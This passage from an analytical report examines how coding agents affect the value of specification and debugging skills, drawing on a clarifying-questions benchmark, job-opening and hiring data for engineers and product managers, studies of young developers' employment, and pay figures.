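Agents do better when their instructions tell them to ask questions. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, each of the 100 tasks came from an Upwork job worth at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then had to build the software without further help. Two models also attempted the tasks in two other setups, one with no client to ask and one with the complete requirements from the start. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which they passed every test.

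| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

By asking questions, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 62% of what it had lost through the incomplete request, and GLM-5.3 Flash recovered 52%. Complete requirements cut each model's remaining failures by about half, so a person who writes everything down at the start still adds a lot, at least with these models. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% after asking questions.

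Each task had about five requirements, and missing one was enough to fail, as in *HiL-Bench*. The agents may therefore have been fairly close to a finished product in many of the tasks they failed.

Li and colleagues also had the agents answer questions about what the client wanted, to separate understanding from coding. Depending on the model, an agent's code met the requirement 86% to 91% of the time when its answer was correct and 34% to 68% of the time when its answer was wrong. Across models, agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. At the clinic, asking the agent to explain what it is about to build would take minutes and could expose some of these mistakes before it writes any code.

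The simulated client made the task easier than it often is in practice. The client had the complete requirements, and a separate supervisor agent checked its replies before the coding agent saw them. A real client may not have decided what should happen when two patients choose the same slot, or may answer a question about one doctor without mentioning that another keeps a paper diary.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that asking too many questions wastes the user's effort and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant information. An agent also has to recognise when a request is incomplete, which the models in *Ambig-SWE* (2025) struggled to do.

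### How long the skill will stay valuable

Agents can already draft a specification, ask about gaps in it and build a first version for people to criticise. The product manager may soon be able to tell an agent that patients can't get through on the phone, answer ten questions, and correct what it builds. Writing a clear specification from scratch would then matter less.

A vague request also wastes less time when an agent can rebuild the software quickly. Suppose a vague request produces the right software one time in four, while a careful specification does so four times in five. If attempts are independent, the vague request takes four attempts on average and the specification takes 1.25, or 2.75 fewer. If a developer needs 16 hours to build each version and someone needs an hour to check it, the specification saves about 47 hours. If an agent builds each version with almost no human effort,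 the specification saves only 2.75 hours of checking. A specification that takes three hours to write is therefore well worth writing in the first case but not in the second.

That calculation holds only if an hour is enough to recognise a bad version and a bad version does no harm. Both are reasonable to assume for the layout of a page. But the clinic needs three months to learn whether missed appointments have fallen, so four attempts would take a year. It also can't try out different rules about medical notes on real patients. A careful specification keeps most of its value where mistakes take a long time to show up or are hard to undo.

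Limits often belong in this category, and agents in *AM-Bench* were worst at asking about them. Developers could train agents to ask about limits more often, and a company could write its standing rules once and give them to every agent. The product manager would then not have to remember the clinic's rule about medical notes. But somebody would still have to notice when a new product needs a rule that nobody has written.

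Developers also bring agents more design work. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a second study with Sarkar, covering 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Requests about architecture, the overall structure of a program, rose by 52%. But messages per user rose by 44% overall, so if both figures count messages in the same way, architecture's share of the total grew by only about 6%. Cursor published these results and sells the tool. The figures also don't show whether people asked agents to make design decisions or to carry out decisions they had already made. In Anthropic's sessions, people still made most of the planning decisions.

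If agents become good interviewers, skill at writing specifications will probably lose value sooner than the knowledge that goes into them. The receptionist might never have thought to write that a 30-minute procedure can't go into a 10-minute gap, but she could answer immediately if an agent asked. Many people who know their work well but write poor specifications could then direct an agent, and good specification writers would have less of an advantage. That advantage would shrink less on new products, where neither the agent nor the people it asks know yet which questions matter.

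## What hiring and pay show

If companies have come to value specification and problem discovery more, they should be hiring more people who do these things well, or paying them more. Job data can test this only roughly. Statistical offices and job sites count titles, such as "software engineer" or "product manager", and each title covers several skills. Employers also act on expectations, so a company that thinks agents will soon fix its bugs may stop hiring people for that work before any agent can do it.

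Agents have also made job titles less informative. The clinic's product manager could now build the rescheduling page, and an engineer could phone the patients, without either getting a new title. Northwestern's *The Rise of Product Engineers* describes designers who ship nearly finished code because their agent works from files containing the engineers' conventions. If the clinic advertised for a second product manager, job sites would count another product management opening, even if the clinic mainly wanted someone who could build software.

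### Engineers per product manager

Ng reports that some teams have gone from about eight engineers per product manager to as few as one. If many companies were doing this, openings for product managers should be growing much faster than openings for engineers.

*State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports counts from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. In March 2026, these companies had more than 7,300 openings for product managers, 75% above the low of early 2023, and more than 67,000 for engineers. The lowest counts in this table come from two April reports by TrueUp, *Engineering Job Report* (2026) and *Product Manager Job Report* (2026).

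| Date | Openings for product managers | Openings for engineers | Engineers per product manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest counts | 4,113 | 37,982 | 9.2 |
| March 2026 | 7,300 | 67,000 | 9.2 |
| April 2026 | 7,128 | 64,452 | 9.0 |

Openings for engineers and product managers had both grown by about three-quarters from their lows, and companies were advertising for roughly nine engineers for every product manager, as they had at the bottom of the market. The earlier ratio is approximate because the two lows may have come in different months.

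When companies change their ratio of engineers to product managers, the ratio in their job openings should change even more than the ratio in their teams. Suppose a company has 80 engineers and 10 product managers, a tenth of each leave every year, and it wants to go from eight engineers per product manager to four by hiring. That year it would advertise for eight engineers and 11 product managers. A ratio of nine engineering openings to one for product managers therefore suggests that few technology companies were planning such a change in the spring. But a company can also have its engineers make the product decisions, as Ng says the fastest teams do, and then the ratio of titles needn't change.

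Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, found that by November openings for product managers had grown 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. The number of engineering openings per product manager opening therefore fell by about 8% in almost four years, whereas a change from eight to one would be a fall of 88%. Engineering openings had grown only 2.5% in the past year and were below their March level.

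### Openings are not hires

Both series start from the slump that followed the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so growth since then looks large. But hiring has fallen every year since its 2022 peak, according to Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes. It counted 239,000 software engineers hired in the United States at the peak and about 113,000 in the year to April 2026.

Product managers did better in the same data, mainly because hiring for them fell less than for other roles. Their share of hiring rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%, while none of the other four core roles, including engineering, gained share, so the number of engineers hired per product manager must have fallen by at least about a quarter. This is the best support in the job data for Ng's prediction, but the ratio is still far from one engineer per product manager.

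According to SignalFire's *Flatter, leaner, more technical* (2026), however, engineering held up better than nearly every other function at the largest technology companies, while product, design and marketing did not. Voss cites figures from the same investment firm showing that engineering's share of hiring rose from 46% to 55% after 2019. SignalFire's data and the earlier counts cover different companies and start in different years, so product management may be gaining in the industry as a whole while the biggest employers cut it.

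Mind the Product's *What the data tells us about tech and PM lay offs* (2026), again using data from Live Data Technologies, reports that the number of product managers at US technology companies has also fallen, by 28% since the 2022 peak. The number of vice-presidents fell by 38% and directors by 35%, compared with 21% for senior product managers who don't manage anyone. This would fit the idea that companies still value people who talk to customers and write the specification, but companies have been removing layers of management in engineering too, so the pattern may have little to do with problem discovery.

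Openings and hires have diverged most clearly for engineers. Since January 2024, openings have risen 44% while hiring has fallen 17%. In a steady market, the number of openings equals the number filled each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. To produce both changes, the average opening would have to stay up about 73% longer (1.44 / 0.83). This estimate is rough because the openings are worldwide, the hires are American, and some advertisements never lead to a hire.

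Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to hire even as demand for them slows. The difficulty could also come from how employers and applicants find each other. *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026) draws on descriptions of the market from more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders. One chief executive received about 1,000 applications a day, of which perhaps two were relevant, and had mostly stopped reading them. Meanwhile, experienced engineers got no replies to their applications.

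Chain of Thought's *Is AI taking software engineering jobs?* (2026) reports figures discussed with the head of Greenhouse, which makes recruiting software. Applications rose 239% after ChatGPT's launch, and 75% fewer reached the hiring stage. If the 75% refers to the share of applications that succeed, then total hires fell by only about 15%, and most of the change comes from extra applications. An opening that stays up for months may therefore mean that a skill is scarce, or that the employer has too many applications to find the right applicant.

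### Young developers and experienced ones

The difference between beginners and experienced staff is larger than the difference between engineers and product managers. Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Chandar & Chen — Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of monthly records from the payroll company ADP, which covers more than 25 million workers. The study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers since late 2022.

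*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the latest revision, which puts the gap at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% on the same measure in July 2025. The gap compares young people in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the first group fell about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the second grew about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, or 19% below the level that equal growth would have produced. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

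Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained ground in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and mentors.

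This is encouraging for anyone whose skill comes from practice, but it isn't a reason to favour debugging over problem discovery, or the reverse. An engineer who knows where an old payment system tends to break has tacit knowledge, and so does a product manager who can tell when a customer is just being polite.

*AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (Voss, July 2026) covers only software developers, using numbers read off a chart in an earlier version of the payroll study. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was down 19% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of those aged 41 to 49 was up 14%. This 19% is an actual fall in employment, unlike the 19% gap in the August revision. The youngest group makes up only about 8% of developers, so its losses took about 1.5 percentage points off the growth in total developer employment, which still rose 4.4%. Voss notes that age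 is an imperfect stand-in for experience, since a 35-year-old can also be new to the job.

Voss also compared occupations in figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation | Change in employment, May 2024 to May 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −16 |
| Web developers | −11 |
| Software testers | −6.5 |
| Software developers | +2 |
| Systems analysts | +4.4 |
| Data scientists | +12 |

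The Bureau uses "computer programmer" for people who write code to someone else's specification. Voss concludes that jobs writing code to order are disappearing, while jobs that require judgment about what code should exist are growing. Systems analysts, who work out what an organisation needs from its software, fit this conclusion well. The fall in tester jobs counts against the view that verification is gaining value. But developers and agents may now do the verification, in which case the skill could have become more valuable even as tester jobs declined. Some of the changes in the table could also reflect relabelling, since an employer that starts calling its programmers "software developers" lowers the count for one occupation and raises it for another without changing anyone's work.

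A third study, by Lichtinger and Hosseini at Harvard, looks at when companies adopt AI. According to Roaming Pigs' *The Junior Developer Extinction Event*, it used 62 million LinkedIn profiles and found that companies cut junior hiring by 9–10% within six quarters of adopting AI, even before AI could replace those roles. This method connects the cuts to AI more directly than looking at occupations does. But companies that adopt early may differ in other ways, such as being under more pressure to save money. And if companies cut junior hiring before AI could do the work, the cuts reflect managers' expectations of AI, which may turn out to be wrong.

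### Interest rates, taxes and earlier over-hiring

AI isn't the only possible cause. Borrowing was almost free until 2022, and technology companies hired heavily for projects that might pay off years later. Then interest rates rose, and a change to Section 174 of the US tax code made companies spread their deductions for development costs over several years. Many also had more staff than they needed after the pandemic. Voss adds that companies blamed AI for only about 4.5% of the layoffs they announced in 2025.

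Voss replies that none of this explains why the damage is so concentrated among people aged 22 to 25. But a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group first, whatever causes the freeze. Each year a company's 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the group, and only new hires can replace them. After two years without hiring, the company has hardly any 22- or 23-year-olds but still has 45-year-olds.

The comparison with less exposed occupations is a better reply, because an economy-wide hiring freeze would have affected young people in those occupations too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that the gap remains when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates. The gap kept widening well after rates had peaked. Fortune (2026) says it widened by about half a percentage point a month, although the increase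 from 15% to 19% over 11 months is closer to a third of a point a month.

These checks make it more likely that AI has affected young workers in general, but they are much weaker evidence about software. A gap that remains when computer occupations are excluded must come from other work, such as customer service. It doesn't show how much of the fall among young developers was due to AI and how much to a bust in the technology industry, and both could have contributed.

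Timing raises further doubts about AI's role. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring conditions for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes in a policy brief that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the very end of that year, so it can't have caused much of what happened in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that young workers in exposed jobs had roughly regained their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, and later fell below it.

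For developers, Voss finds the steepest decline in 2024 and early 2025 and attributes it to assistants that had begun to complete whole tasks. But coding agents arrived only in early 2025, too late to explain the decline in most of that period. Chatbots and autocomplete may have caused some of it, or managers may have been acting on what they expected to come next.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns descriptive. They caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. Their estimates also depend more than before on how they adjust for changes in each company's overall hiring.

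A recovery in hiring could help distinguish between the explanations, because over-hiring corrects itself while agents remain. US software job postings on Indeed reached their low in May 2025, then rose for 13 straight months. By October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that listings were up 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment was down 20%. So far, beginners don't seem to be benefiting from the recovery, which would not be expected if employers were only correcting over-hiring.

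Some people in the industry think employers are wrong to do this. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a February retreat where participants argued that junior developers are more profitable than ever, because AI gets them past the early period in which they cost more than they contribute. The participants worried more about mid-level engineers hired during the boom who never learned the fundamentals. If AI help slows learning to debug, as Anthropic's trial suggests, juniors could become profitable sooner but end up worse at finding faults.

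### What employers ask for

Advertisements can show more than titles do, because they describe the work. TrueUp's April reports divide openings by level.

| Level | Product managers (%) | Engineers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internship | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Entry and middle | 35.1 | 44.9 |
| Senior | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Above senior | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| Director or vice-president | 6.3 | 0.9 |

Most openings in both fields are for senior roles or higher, with 63% in product management and 53% in engineering. That leaves about 2,500 entry-level and mid-level product openings worldwide, compared with almost 29,000 in engineering. A graduate who gives up on coding jobs for product management is therefore entering a much smaller market. TrueUp groups entry-level and mid-level jobs together, so the number open to beginners is even smaller.

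Python, Claude and Cursor are among the ten tools named most often in advertisements for product managers, while the top ten for engineers are mostly programming languages and cloud services. Employers evidently expect product managers to know something about building software, but the lists don't show whether the job involves shipping code or just making prototypes. The lists also leave out skills that aren't tied to a particular tool, such as debugging, reviewing other people's code or interviewing customers.

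IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring and has redesigned the junior role to involve more customer contact and specification and less time writing code, according to Voss. If the redesign works, beginners could learn to find and describe problems much earlier than engineers used to. Voss contrasts IBM with Salesforce, which hired no engineers in its last fiscal year.

LeadDev's *The great engineer hiring paradox* (2025) reports a broader analysis of job data from January 2023 to October 2025. The number of software engineering jobs had held mostly steady since 2024, while employers asked for more skill. The people Orosz interviewed described the same rise in standards. Several American companies, including one offering better pay than 90% of employers, couldn't find engineering managers or "staff" engineers, the level above senior. Staff engineers often handle a system's hardest faults and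 its overall design. But one technology chief said the hard-to-find quality was an ability to cope with constant change, which is a different skill from debugging or specification.

### Engineers who decide what to build

The job of product engineer does combine skills from both ends of the process. PostHog, a software company that employs product engineers, describes them in *What is a product engineer?* as engineers who talk to users, decide what to build, support customers directly and are responsible for revenue as well as code. At the clinic, one product engineer could call the patients, write the specification, direct the agent and deal with the duplicate reminders.

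Demand for the title "product engineer" has grown quickly from very little. Pendo, which sells software to product teams, counts about 100 mentions of it a week, up roughly 335% since June 2020, when there must have been about 23 a week. Pendo says the growth didn't really begin until May 2025. The number is still tiny compared with more than 60,000 open engineering jobs, though many employers may want the same combination of skills without using the title.

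A technical lead at a small startup in Los Angeles told Orosz that product engineers were hard to find, and that they would rather hire somebody with great judgment who was behind on AI than somebody with an elaborate set of agents. Another engineer he interviewed, who claimed to fit the profile perfectly, was looking for a job and struggling to get noticed. It is hard to tell from these interviews whether product engineers are scarce or just difficult to recognise from a CV.

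### Pay

If employers were competing hard for people who can specify or debug, pay should rise, unless enough other people could do the work. The payroll study finds little change in base pay so far, but base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of senior engineers' earnings. Many of the people Orosz interviewed were unhappy that offers were the lowest in years even though employers had become more demanding. The exceptions were AI engineers and people at AI companies.

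The clearest pay premium is for experience with AI itself. In an earlier part of the same series, Orosz found that AI engineering pays more than software engineering. Pin, a recruiting company, notes that LinkedIn ranked AI engineer as the fastest-growing job in the United States for the second year running. The higher pay is for people who build AI systems, so an engineer who debugs an agent's code for a clinic wouldn't necessarily get it.

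Pay figures for the other jobs are hard to compare. Voss puts a product engineer's pay at $240,000. Jobmeerkat's *Product jobs recap for the week of 2026-10-19 to 2026-10-25* (2026) gives a median advertised range of $200,000 to $240,000 for product roles, but it covers only 30 remote listings, several of them for very senior roles. These figures don't show that adding engineering to product skills raises pay, because the employers, locations and levels of experience all differ.

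Average pay can also rise without anybody getting a raise. Suppose a company has eight senior developers who earn $200,000 each and two juniors who earn $100,000 each. The average is $180,000. If one junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises about 5%, to about $189,000. When companies employ fewer juniors, a comparison of average pay over time will overstate how much the remaining staff's skills have gained in value.

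None of these studies measures how much employers pay for debugging or specification alone. A job advertisement that mentions debugging usually also lists a programming language, years of experience and perhaps industry knowledge, with one salary for the whole set. Employers may leave debugging out of advertisements for staff engineers because they take it for granted at that level. A large premium for finding the faults that agents miss could then look like ordinary pay for seniority.
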